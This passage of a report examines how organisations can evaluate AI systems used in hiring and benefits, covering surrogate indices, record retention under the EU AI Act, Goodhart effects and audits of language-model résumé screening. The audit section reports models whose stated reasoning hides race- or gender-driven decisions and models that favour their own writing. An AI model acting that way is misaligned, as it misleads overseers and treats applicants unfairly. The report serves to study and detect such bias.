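The trial measured the average benefit of the recommendations. It can't identify which individual placements were mistakes.

### When the model has been replaced

The Swiss trial took more than six and a half years from the first placement to the published result. Many organizations replace their models much sooner than that. Suppose an agency introduces a new model every January, and the outcome it cares about takes three years to appear.

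| January | Model introduced | Models with complete three-year results |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A | None |
| 2028 | B | None |
| 2029 | C | None |
| 2030 | D | None |
| 2031 | E | A |
| 2032 | F | A and B |

The last people model A assessed, in December 2027, reach the three-year mark in December 2030, so the agency gets A's full results when it is about to introduce model E. Wisconsin's delay was even longer. Its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade no later than 2015–16, because later students hadn't finished high school. The students it assessed were due to graduate in 2025, two years after the system closed.

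A finding about model A can still be useful if it concerns something that hasn't changed. If tutoring didn't help the students A flagged, a more accurate model is unlikely to help unless it picks students who respond better to tutoring. In Wisconsin, five schools accounted for 10% of dropouts, and Perdomo and colleagues found that choosing students by school and district alone would have identified a group at least as suitable for help as the individual scores did. This finding doesn't depend much on which year's model the state used, though it may not apply in states with less segregated schools.

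An organization can also test a method instead of a single model. During the Swiss trial, Bansak and colleagues retrained GeoMatch about every three months on new data but kept its inputs, type of model, goal and placement rules the same. The result therefore applies to the whole procedure, including the retraining. However, keeping the procedure fixed meant they couldn't adopt better methods that appeared during the trial.

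The agency can also use the saved inputs to run model E on the people from 2027 and check whether it would have made the same recommendations as A. If the two agree in 90% of cases, A's results are good evidence for most of what E does. For the other 10%, the agency needs people who happened to receive what E would have recommended. The Swiss comparison group could provide some, because its members went to randomly drawn cantons, but only about 9% of them ended up where GeoMatch would have sent them. If a new model had a similar overlap, 1,000 comparison cases would provide about 90 useful ones, too few to detect a gain of a few points. E must also not have been trained on these people's outcomes, or the test will overstate its performance.

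Old results are least useful for predicting a new model's particular errors. If a vendor replaces a scoring formula with a language model, the agency can't assume that the new system misses the same people or treats groups the same way. Circumstances can also change while the method stays the same, as the difference between GeoMatch's early and later results suggests.

### How long organizations must keep records

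The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and decisions about benefits. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* (AI Act Service Desk) requires the organization using a system to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. An employer that kept its logs for only six months would delete them before its recruits had finished a year in the job.

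The company that supplies the system has a broader duty under the AI Act's *Article 72* (AI Act Service Desk). It must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The article doesn't require a comparison group or any attempt to find out what happened to the people the system turned down.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't postpone the article on monitoring, and Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates that duty from August 2, 2026 for AI in products. But the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect for now, because the regulation postponed the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that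 monitoring is supposed to check. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

Systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore keep an old hiring model exempt by not changing its design significantly. The regulation also lets organizations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias, but they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An agency that deletes this data in 2028 may be unable to check in 2030 whether long-term outcomes differed between ethnic groups.

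Since October 2025, employment regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. That is long enough to compare a hiring decision with its outcome three years later, but the regulations don't require employers to do so.

### Linking records or running a survey

Most of the cost of linking records is fixed, because the organization has to negotiate access, set up secure computers and pay an analyst whether it follows 500 people or 50,000. A survey costs more with every person and every round of interviews.

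Suppose linking records costs $150,000 plus $1 per person, while each interview costs $100 and the organization interviews everyone once a year for three years. For 5,000 people, linking would cost $155,000 and interviewing them would cost $1.5 million. The two methods would cost the same at about 500 people, or about 1,000 if the fixed cost of linking doubled. These prices are illustrative, and the real fixed cost depends heavily on how willing the other agencies are to share their records.

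Surveys also lose more people. If 40% don't reply, the true employment rate could lie anywhere within a range 40 points wide, compared with 2.5 points for the comparison group in the Swiss trial. But interviewers can ask about things that official records leave out, such as unreported work or whether someone likes the job. An organization can combine the methods by linking everyone's records and interviewing a random sample of a few hundred. Interviewing 300 people once would cost $30,000 at the same price per interview, and would help estimate how many people with no employment record have a job.

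## Estimating late outcomes from early ones

An agency has to wait three years for a three-year outcome, however good its records are. It can use a surrogate index to forecast that outcome from early measurements. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *The Surrogate Index* for the common situation where a new experiment has produced only early results, but older data on other people contain both early and late ones.

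An analyst uses the older data to learn how the early measures predict the late outcome. She then applies that prediction to everyone in both arms of the experiment (those who got the new treatment and those who didn't) and compares the averages. Let *S* be a person's early results, *X* their background before the experiment and *Y* the late outcome. The index is the average late outcome of people in the older data with the same early results and background:

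*μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*].

In a randomized experiment, the estimated effect is then

*τ̂* = (average *μ* in the treated arm) − (average *μ* in the comparison arm).

This estimate equals the true long-term effect, apart from chance, under two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through what the early measures capture, so people with the same early results and background have the same late prospects in either arm. It fails if, for example, smaller classes raise later earnings by building social skills that test scores miss. Comparability means that the relationship between early results and late outcomes is the same in the experiment as in the older data. An analyst can't test either assumption with these data alone, because they include nobody whose treatment and late outcome are both known.

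### A hiring example

Suppose an employer wants to know whether an AI screening tool leads to hires who perform better after three years. It randomly picks half of 1,000 vacancies to fill with the tool's help, fills the rest in the usual way, and checks after 90 days which hires have stayed and how supervisors rate them. Its files on earlier recruits show how many with each 90-day result were still there and performing well after three years.

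| Result after 90 days | Earlier recruits performing well after three years | Recruits hired the usual way | Recruits hired with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0% | 100 | 50 |
| Stayed, low rating | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| Stayed, high rating | 60% | 200 | 250 |

The index for the usual method is (0.2 × 200 + 0.6 × 200)/500, or 32%. For the AI it is (0.2 × 200 + 0.6 × 250)/500, or 38%. The employer can therefore forecast a gain of 6 percentage points nearly three years early.

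The forecast is also more precise than the late result would be, because the index leaves out the luck that affects people between day 90 and the end of year three. Its 95% range runs from about 3 to 9 points, compared with about 0 to 12 if the employer waited and counted good performers directly. But the narrower range is right only if both assumptions hold, and it doesn't widen when they fail.

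### The California test

Athey and her co-authors tested the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California program that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomized trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers set Riverside's later results aside and tried to predict them from the first few quarters. They learned the relationship between early and late results from 13,725 people at three other California sites, ignoring who had received the program there. For comparison, they calculated a simple estimate that assumes the average effect so far will continue.

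| Quarters of early results | Simple estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. The simple estimate was nearly double that result because the program's effect faded. For earnings, the index estimated a gain of $239 a quarter, and the actual gain was $249.

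This result is good, though a little less impressive than it looks. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the index had to forecast only the rest. The researchers also already knew the actual nine-year average when they judged six quarters to be enough.

Athey and colleagues had the hidden data, so they could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable with six quarters of results, but comparability failed. People in Riverside worked about 1 point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record. This had little effect on the estimate, probably because a gap that affects both arms equally cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Without assuming comparability, the data were consistent with anything from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. They therefore want researchers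 to build a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

### When the forecast points the wrong way

Suppose the employer's AI favors overqualified applicants, who perform well at once and then leave for better jobs. The 90-day results are the same as before, so the index still shows a gain of 6 points. After three years, however, 110 of the 250 highly rated AI recruits are performing well instead of the expected 150, and 20 of the 200 with low ratings instead of 40. That makes 130 of 500, or 26%, which is 6 points below the 32% for the usual method, even though the AI improved both early measures.

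Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It can occur even when a higher early measure is good for everyone. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains this with the example of a subscription service. Suppose a change leads 900 loyal subscribers to watch two more hours a week and 100 wavering subscribers to watch one hour less. Average viewing rises by 1.7 hours a week, but if 10 of the wavering subscribers cancel as a result, the service has fewer subscribers than before.

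Facebook saw a reversal of this kind when it stopped using some quality signals, including one against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

Placing a welfare client in a job doesn't always raise the client's later earnings. Detroit assigned welfare clients in rotation to contractors, some of which placed more people in temporary jobs than others. Autor and Houseman, in *Do Temporary Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low Skilled Workers*, used this rotation to show that temporary placements didn't improve later earnings and may have reduced them, while direct-hire jobs raised earnings substantially over seven quarters. An index that recorded only whether someone had found work would score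 both kinds of job the same.

A large US job-training program of the same era judged its centers by participants' employment and pay when they left and 13 weeks later. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used a randomized trial at 16 centers to compare these measures with the program's effects over 18 and 30 months. The measures didn't predict the effects, and some were negatively related to them. They covered only participants, so a center could score well by enrolling people who would have found jobs anyway. Comparing two randomized groups removes that problem, but the comparison still misses any effects that the early measures don't capture.

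### Why tuning an AI on the proxy makes failure likelier

A proxy is a measure used in place of the outcome an organization cares about. A proxy that describes people well can still work badly for choosing among them, because picking the people with the highest scores also tends to pick those whose scores are most inflated by error.

Suppose an AI scores 1,000 applicants by how well they are likely to do in their first 90 days. The top 20 are fast starters who rarely last, and only 10% of them would be performing well after three years, compared with 60% of the next 80 and 30% of the other 900. If an employer hires at random, on average 32% of its hires would be performing well after three years. If it hires the top 100, that share rises to 50% and the score looks excellent, but if it hires only the top 20, the share falls to 10%.

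*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models this by treating the proxy as the true goal plus an error. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, selecting harder on the proxy eventually makes results on the goal worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case in which the proxy stays informative however hard one selects on it. An employer can't tell which case it is in from the correlation between proxy and goal among past recruits, because it chose them by other means. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, a proxy needs testing under the selection pressure it will face in use.

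Tuning can also change what the proxy measures. An AI rewarded for 90-day retention may learn to favor applicants filling a six-month gap before college, since nearly all of them will stay 90 days. If the older data contain few such people, the index will predict the same long-term outcomes for them as for ordinary recruits who stayed. Sigerson and colleagues describe a version of this problem on online platforms. A team notices that users active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and starts sending notifications every 7 days. This raises activity on day 7, but that activity no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

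Even choosing between finished models introduces some error. If the employer tests ten versions of its tool in separate experiments like the one above, and none is better than the usual method, the best-looking version will still show a gain of about 2 points on average. A new experiment on that version would correct for this luck, but it wouldn't show whether the version's recruits leave in their second year.

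Using a broader index helps. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared customer-targeting policies by their revenue over 18 months. Policies designed to maximize revenue in the first one to six months didn't detectably beat the existing policy, but one based on a surrogate index did better. Sigerson and colleagues add that the surrogate-index policy did about as well as one based on the true long-term outcome, although the comparison was too small to rule out a sizable difference.

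### Later validation studies

The method has done best on online platforms. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 14-day forecasts with 63-day results for 1,098 variants in 200 Netflix tests. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because most variants had no clear effect and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. Of the variants Netflix would have launched using the forecast, 79% had a clear benefit at 63 days and none were clearly harmful. The forecast identified 65% of all the variants that had a clear benefit at 63 days.

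Results are worse for social programs. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the index on nine trials of programs such as cash grants and deworming in poorer countries, where outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years later. On average, the index captured only about half of the true effect. They suspect the early measures missed some of the ways the programs helped. The bias was no smaller where the model predicted individual outcomes more accurately, so accurate predictions of who will succeed are not enough reason for an employer to trust its index.

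Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, found a similar shortfall in Job Corps, an American training program for disadvantaged young people. They used earnings and employment in the second and third years to forecast the fourth. The estimated gain from the index was $7 a week, while the trial showed $15. They had split one trial at random to create the "old" and "new" data, so a change in the relationship between early and late outcomes can't explain the gap.

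Their explanation is that training keeps people out of work at first. Low early earnings can therefore reflect either time spent training or low ability, and the index treats both as a bad sign. When they adjusted for ability using other information about participants, the estimate rose to $16, but its margin of error more than doubled.

The index can also overstate an effect. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that good early results often attract further investment. If the employer used to give highly rated recruits extra training, some of their 60% success rate came from the training. If the employer has since cut that training, the forecast will be too high.

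For their 2026 review, Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought short-term and long-term effects are rarely opposite in direction, except in a few areas such as pricing and content quality. This is informed opinion more than systematic evidence, since platforms run few long experiments and usually stop the obviously bad ones early. Platforms can check their forecasts against many past tests, which few employers or benefit agencies could do.

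### How often to collect the late outcome

The experts agreed that validating a surrogate index requires at least some long-run experiments, but they didn't say how often to run them. They warned that an index works well only for treatments similar to those used to build it, and goes out of date as those treatments change. An employer that changes its AI every year should therefore follow some of each year's recruits, in both arms, until the late outcome is known.

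This needn't involve many people. In the example of the overqualified recruits, the index predicted that 38% of the AI's choices would do well, but the true figure was 26%. Following about 120 of them would usually be enough to detect that 12-point gap, while a 4-point gap would take about 1,100. The employer already has performance records for its own staff, so the main burden is continuing to fill some vacancies the usual way.

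Following both arms also helps explain a wrong forecast. If recruits in both arms do worse than predicted, the old relationship between early and late outcomes has probably changed, and the employer can re-estimate it from newer data. If only the AI's recruits do worse than predicted, the early measures miss something about the people it chooses, and the employer needs better measures or a different tool.

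The employer can get a partial answer sooner by using the 90-day results to forecast performance after one year and checking that forecast when the year is up. An inaccurate forecast would be a useful early warning, but an accurate one would be only mildly reassuring, because the overqualified recruits might not leave until their second year.

Some changes, such as a different rating form or a new pay scale, call for a new check right away. Supervisors may also rate more generously once they know that ratings decide whether the company keeps the tool. *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, which draws on the American job-training centers, warns that staff get better at exploiting a measure as they gain experience with it, so designers should expect to revise it regularly.

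## Correspondence audits of hiring and benefits AI

A correspondence audit compares the answers to applications that differ in one irrelevant feature. It gives results within days or weeks, whereas a surrogate index can't forecast anything until an organization has hired someone and observed them for a while. The audit's results cover rejected applicants as well as accepted ones, because the auditor sees the answer to every application she sends.

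### From matched applications to a callback gap

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether employers treat Black and White applicants differently. She writes résumés with comparable schooling and experience, then randomly gives each one either a name common among Black Americans or a name common among White Americans. She gives each fictitious applicant a phone number and an email address, applies for real jobs, and records what share of each group hears back. The difference between the two shares is the callback gap. Because the names are assigned at random, the two sets of résumés are equally strong on average, so a gap too large to be chance must come from the names.

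*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) provides the benchmark for human employers. The researchers sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, with a day or two between pairs to avoid raising suspicion. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names.

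Kline and colleagues found no clear differences in callbacks among individual first names within each race and sex. Names can also signal social class, and this result makes it less likely that employers were responding to class instead of race.

The racial gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero because some companies favored men and others favored women. Gaps varied little between the outside software systems that ran the companies' hiring websites, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain why some companies discriminated more than others.

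An auditor needs many applications to measure a gap this small. The formula for comparing two error rates in a holdout also works for callback rates. To tell 25% from 23%, she needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [0.25 × 0.75 + 0.23 × 0.77]/0.02² ≈ 7,200

applications in each group. Kline and colleagues sent almost six times as many because they also wanted to compare companies. They aimed to send each company 1,000 applications, or 500 per group. By the same formula, a sample of that size would reliably reveal only a gap of about 7.6 points. Comparing applications for the same job makes the test somewhat more precise, because an employer that has already filled a job will ignore everyone who applies for it.

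### Why an AI model is easier to test

An employer would notice if it received the same résumé twice under different names. An AI model can process each request separately, so an auditor can submit one résumé under both names and change nothing else. She can set the model to always give its most likely answer, which removes most of the randomness. She can change details in benefit claims or requests for policy advice just as easily.

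With identical résumés, only the pairs that get different answers contribute to the gap. Let *s* be the share of these split pairs and *g* the gap. The auditor then needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*s* − *g*²)/*g*²

pairs. If the two answers in each pair were unrelated, with callback rates of 25% and 23%, about 36.5% of pairs would split and she would again need about 7,200. For one older language model, only 5.8% of pairs split. At that rate, 1,130 pairs are enough to detect a two-point gap.

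Auditing a model also costs far less than sending applications to employers. Kline and colleagues submitted applications over a year and a half, with a pause for the pandemic, and relied on a large team of student volunteers. If each answer from a model costs a tenth of a cent, testing 1,130 pairs costs $2.26. But the audit tests the model only with the auditor's instructions. An employer's results also depend on its own instructions, its cut-off and what its recruiters do with the model's answer.

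### Conflicting results on language models

An early study suggested that AI screening was heavily biased against Black applicants. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment with three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar the texts are. Wilson and Caliskan put different names on 554 résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions, and selected the closest 10% for each job. White names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. Men's names did better in 52% and women's in 11%.

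These percentages count tests, so they don't show how large the gaps were. Wilson and Caliskan also chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black ones, to reflect the US population. The models may therefore have been responding partly to how common a name was.

Later studies of chat models mostly found smaller gaps in the opposite direction. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favored women and non-White candidates for teaching jobs. An earlier version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, explains the method. The researchers took the résumés and interview transcripts of 801 real applicants to a Texas school district and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models then rated the applicants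 from 1 to 5.

Gaebler and colleagues also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, to check that the new names signaled both as intended. They varied the experiment on one model, GPT-3.5, and the pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

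Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants, using the same kinds of names as Kline and colleagues. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means the model favored White names, and a negative gap means it favored Black names.

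| Model | Callback rate | Gap (percentage points) | Split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 48% | −0.61 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favored White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names and four showed no clear gap. Chance could explain two of the nine gaps, given how many models the researchers tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most of the later models favored women.

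A small average gap can hide inconsistent decisions. GPT-oss-120b had almost no gap, yet it gave different answers in nearly 12% of pairs, favoring the White name about as often as the Black one. It called back so few applicants that more than 40% of its callbacks went to someone whose twin, identical except for the name, it rejected. Unless those applicants were exactly on the borderline, one of the two answers was wrong. Some of the splits may be random, since a model can answer identical requests differently even when set to give its most likely answer. An auditor can check this by submitting the same application twice under the same name.

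*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that a model can pass a simple bias test and fail a more realistic one. With short instructions that included a warning against bias, the models tested showed almost no racial gap in interview rates. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% appeared, always in favor of Black and female applicants. The gap for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2% to 11%.

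The models' explanations did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either. An employer that checked only the explanations would have missed the problem.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the models themselves. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected some models when they tried to remove bias after initial training. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the change after 2023. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it directly, and a single model from 2023 is weak evidence about a whole generation of models.

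The model's age can't be the full explanation, because the two teams got opposite results for GPT-3.5. It favored White and male names in Gao and colleagues' test, but non-White and female applicants in Gaebler and colleagues'. The teams may have used different versions, and they set different tasks. Gaebler and colleagues gave the model a full application and asked for a summary and several ratings. Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and the job's title, employer, location and date, and asked for a one-word answer. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which differences caused the opposite results.

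Small changes to the instructions can also interact. In Karvonen and Marks's study, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6% to 9% when the researchers added details about the company Meta. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective. The gaps remained after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause.

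Results also vary by job. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, had models choose between equally qualified candidates. Overall, the models chose White men least often, but for a German-speaking sales job the differences between groups were smaller or reversed.

Gaps in percentage points are also hard to compare when models accept very different shares of applicants. Suppose applicants' scores follow a bell curve and a name shifts the score slightly. The shift changes the decision only for applicants close to the cut-off, and few are close to it when a model accepts 91% of applicants. On this assumption, GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.13 standard deviations. Llama 3.1 8B's larger gap of 3.01 points corresponds to a shift of only 0.08, and the human employers' gap to about 0.07. By this rough measure,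 GPT-3.5-turbo was nearly twice as biased as the employers, although their gaps in points were almost the same.

An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit of the model it uses. It has to test its own instructions, jobs and cut-off, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

### Models that favor their own writing

An audit can detect only the effects of the features it varies. Most audits vary names, but in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang varied whether a person or a language model wrote the résumé. They collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was widely used, had several language models write their own versions, and asked each model to compare its version with the human one.

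The models strongly favored their own versions of the résumés, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% across major models on the paper's measure, where zero means no bias. The results were less consistent when the other résumé came from a different AI model. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

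These figures depend on how well the researchers measured quality. If a model makes a résumé clearer in ways they didn't measure, some of the preference may be justified. But a model's preference for its own style could lead an employer to miss good applicants, and an audit of names would not reveal it, because both résumés in each pair have the same wording. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

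### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained 4.2 million real applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened them all between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model for each position then recommended some applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

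US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to spot possible discrimination. A selection process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most-selected group's and the difference is too large to be chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule.

Examining each position separately gave a different result. About 11% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. About 5% failed for Asian applicants, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have moved forward.

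Pooling hides such cases because a high rate in one job can offset a low rate in another. The example of warehouse and finance jobs comes from Stanford HAI, but the numbers in the table are made up.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 1.17 |
| Finance | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1,100 of 2,000 | 1,200 of 2,000 | 0.92 |

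The finance job clearly fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures pass. A vendor that reports one ratio for all its customers could therefore pass a bias audit even if some of those customers have a serious problem.

A name-swapping audit would not have found these disparities, because the games don't depend on applicants' names. Gaebler and colleagues warn that a model that never receives a name will pass the audit even if it penalizes people for other details that correlate with race. When they removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications, the differences in selection rates between groups hardly changed, and the models could still often infer an applicant's race and gender.

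In a correspondence audit, the auditor knows that the paired applicants are equally qualified, but groups of real applicants may differ in experience or skills, so a difference in their selection rates doesn't prove that any decision was wrong. Most applicants in the pymetrics data also didn't report their race.

The data let Bommasani and colleagues follow individuals from one employer to another. Of the people who applied to four positions, pymetrics models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions had been unrelated, with an average rejection rate of 42%, only about 3% would have been rejected every time. The researchers found no such excess in Kline and colleagues' data. The excess in the pymetrics data could mean that the models repeated the same mistake or that they correctly identified the same weak applicants. Distinguishing between these explanations would require evidence of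 how those people would have performed.

### Fictitious claims and questions for chatbots

A benefit agency can use the same method on the AI that checks its claims. It would copy a set of claims, change only the claimant's nationality, run both versions through the model and count how often the answers differ. The agency is better placed to do this than an outsider, who may break the law by filing false claims. Running the test on a copy of the system also avoids delaying real claimants' payments.

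Britain's advances model flags non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although a watchdog concluded that nationality is not one of the model's risk factors. If that is right, changing only the nationality on an application would not affect whether the model flags it. The agency would learn more if it also changed, one at a time, details that often accompany non-UK nationality, such as a short address history. It would then have to decide whether each detail that affected the result was a fair reason for suspicion.

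Testing caseworkers would take far more claims, because they can't review the same claim twice without noticing. An agency would need about 6,500 fictitious claims in each group to detect the difference between refusal rates of 20% and 22%. That would cost about $780,000 at the $60 per check assumed earlier.

Benefits decisions suit this kind of test better than hiring decisions because the auditor can usually know the right answer in advance. An agency could plant 200 correct claims and 200 wrong ones, then count how many wrong claims the system misses and how many correct ones it flags. But the results would apply only to the kinds of error the auditor thought to plant. To estimate how many real claims are wrong, the agency would still need to check a random sample of them.

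Published tests of this kind on benefit systems are hard to find. Researchers have more often tested chatbots with questions about benefits, which they can do without filing a claim. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) includes a well-designed set, with two questions on each of 50 US benefits. Each question gives all the facts needed to decide whether someone is eligible, and the correct answer is yes for one question in each pair and no for the other.

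The balance matters because the two kinds of error have different consequences. Suppose an official chatbot wrongly tells 10 of 50 eligible people that they don't qualify and 5 of 50 ineligible people that they do. Its overall error rate is 15%, but it turns away 20% of those entitled to help. Because that 20% is based on 50 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. A chatbot that answered no to everything would get half the questions right while turning away every eligible person.

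An auditor can also ask each question in several ways, such as in fluent English and in the English of someone still learning it. If the error rate is 10% for one version and 25% for the other, the chatbot serves some people worse than others. Equal error rates would mean it treats them equally, but both rates could still be high, for example 25%.

Published error rates for official benefits chatbots are also scarce, and the nearest figures concern tools for lawyers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested AI legal research tools on unemployment insurance, including which states let people start a business while still receiving benefits. One commercial tool, Lexis+ AI, found only six of the ten states on the original list. That list was incomplete, and the tool also found two of the additional states the researchers had identified. An auditor therefore has to check the answer key as well as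 the chatbot, especially when rules differ between states or change often.

Chatbots can also affect claimants through the staff who use them. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. An agency should therefore measure a chatbot's error rate before giving the tool to its staff.

### Consistent decisions can still be wrong

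A correspondence audit tests whether irrelevant details change decisions, but not whether those decisions select the right people. Suppose an AI recommends every applicant whose résumé contains an even number of words. Swapping one two-word name for another never changes its answer, so the audit would find no gap and no split pairs, however many pairs it tested.

The rule is still no better than a coin toss, on average, at identifying good applicants. If 400 of 1,000 applicants would do the job well, it recommends about 500 people, of whom about 200 would do well and 300 would not. It misses the other 200 good applicants.

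Suppose a second AI recommends 400 people, of whom 340 would do well, but has a callback gap of two points. It makes 120 errors, compared with 500 for the first. An employer that compared the two only by their audit results would choose the first. The second still needs correcting, because it treats some people unfairly and may be breaking the law, but its gap is a poor measure of how well it chooses overall.

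In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms that people use to screen résumés. Several that seemed relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality".

Castleman and colleagues developed a test in which one candidate is clearly better. They started with a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removed one to three of the required qualifications or added preferred ones. The model had to choose the better résumé or mark the two as equal. When one qualification differed, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which AI had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B did so in only 44% to 50%. In most of its errors, it marked unequal candidates as equal.

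Llama 3.3 70B had also shown no clear racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit. An employer that looked only at the audit could have considered the model a safe choice, even though it often failed to recognize the better candidate. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and larger, newer ones generally did better on the test.

Scores on this test probably overstate how well models screen real applicants. When Castleman and colleagues used real résumés from an online forum instead of generated ones, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. The test also assumes that every qualification in the job description makes someone better at the job. If an employer asks for a degree that the work doesn't require, a model that always chooses graduates over non-graduates will get a perfect score even though it rejects people who could do the job well.

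## Conditional prediction markets: how they work and why prices can mislead

A government could let people bet on what each policy option would achieve. This is an alternative to correspondence audits, which can't show whether a policy would work, and to holdouts, which can't test a reform of a country's only pension system.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. A conditional prediction market also specifies a decision, and traders get their money back if nobody makes it.

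### A worked trade

Suppose a government is considering a wage subsidy and wants employment to be above 75% in two years. It opens two markets on whether that target will be met, one conditional on adopting the subsidy by June and the other on not adopting it. The contracts trade at 62 cents and 55 cents respectively. On the simplest reading, the subsidy would raise the chance of meeting the target by 7 percentage points.

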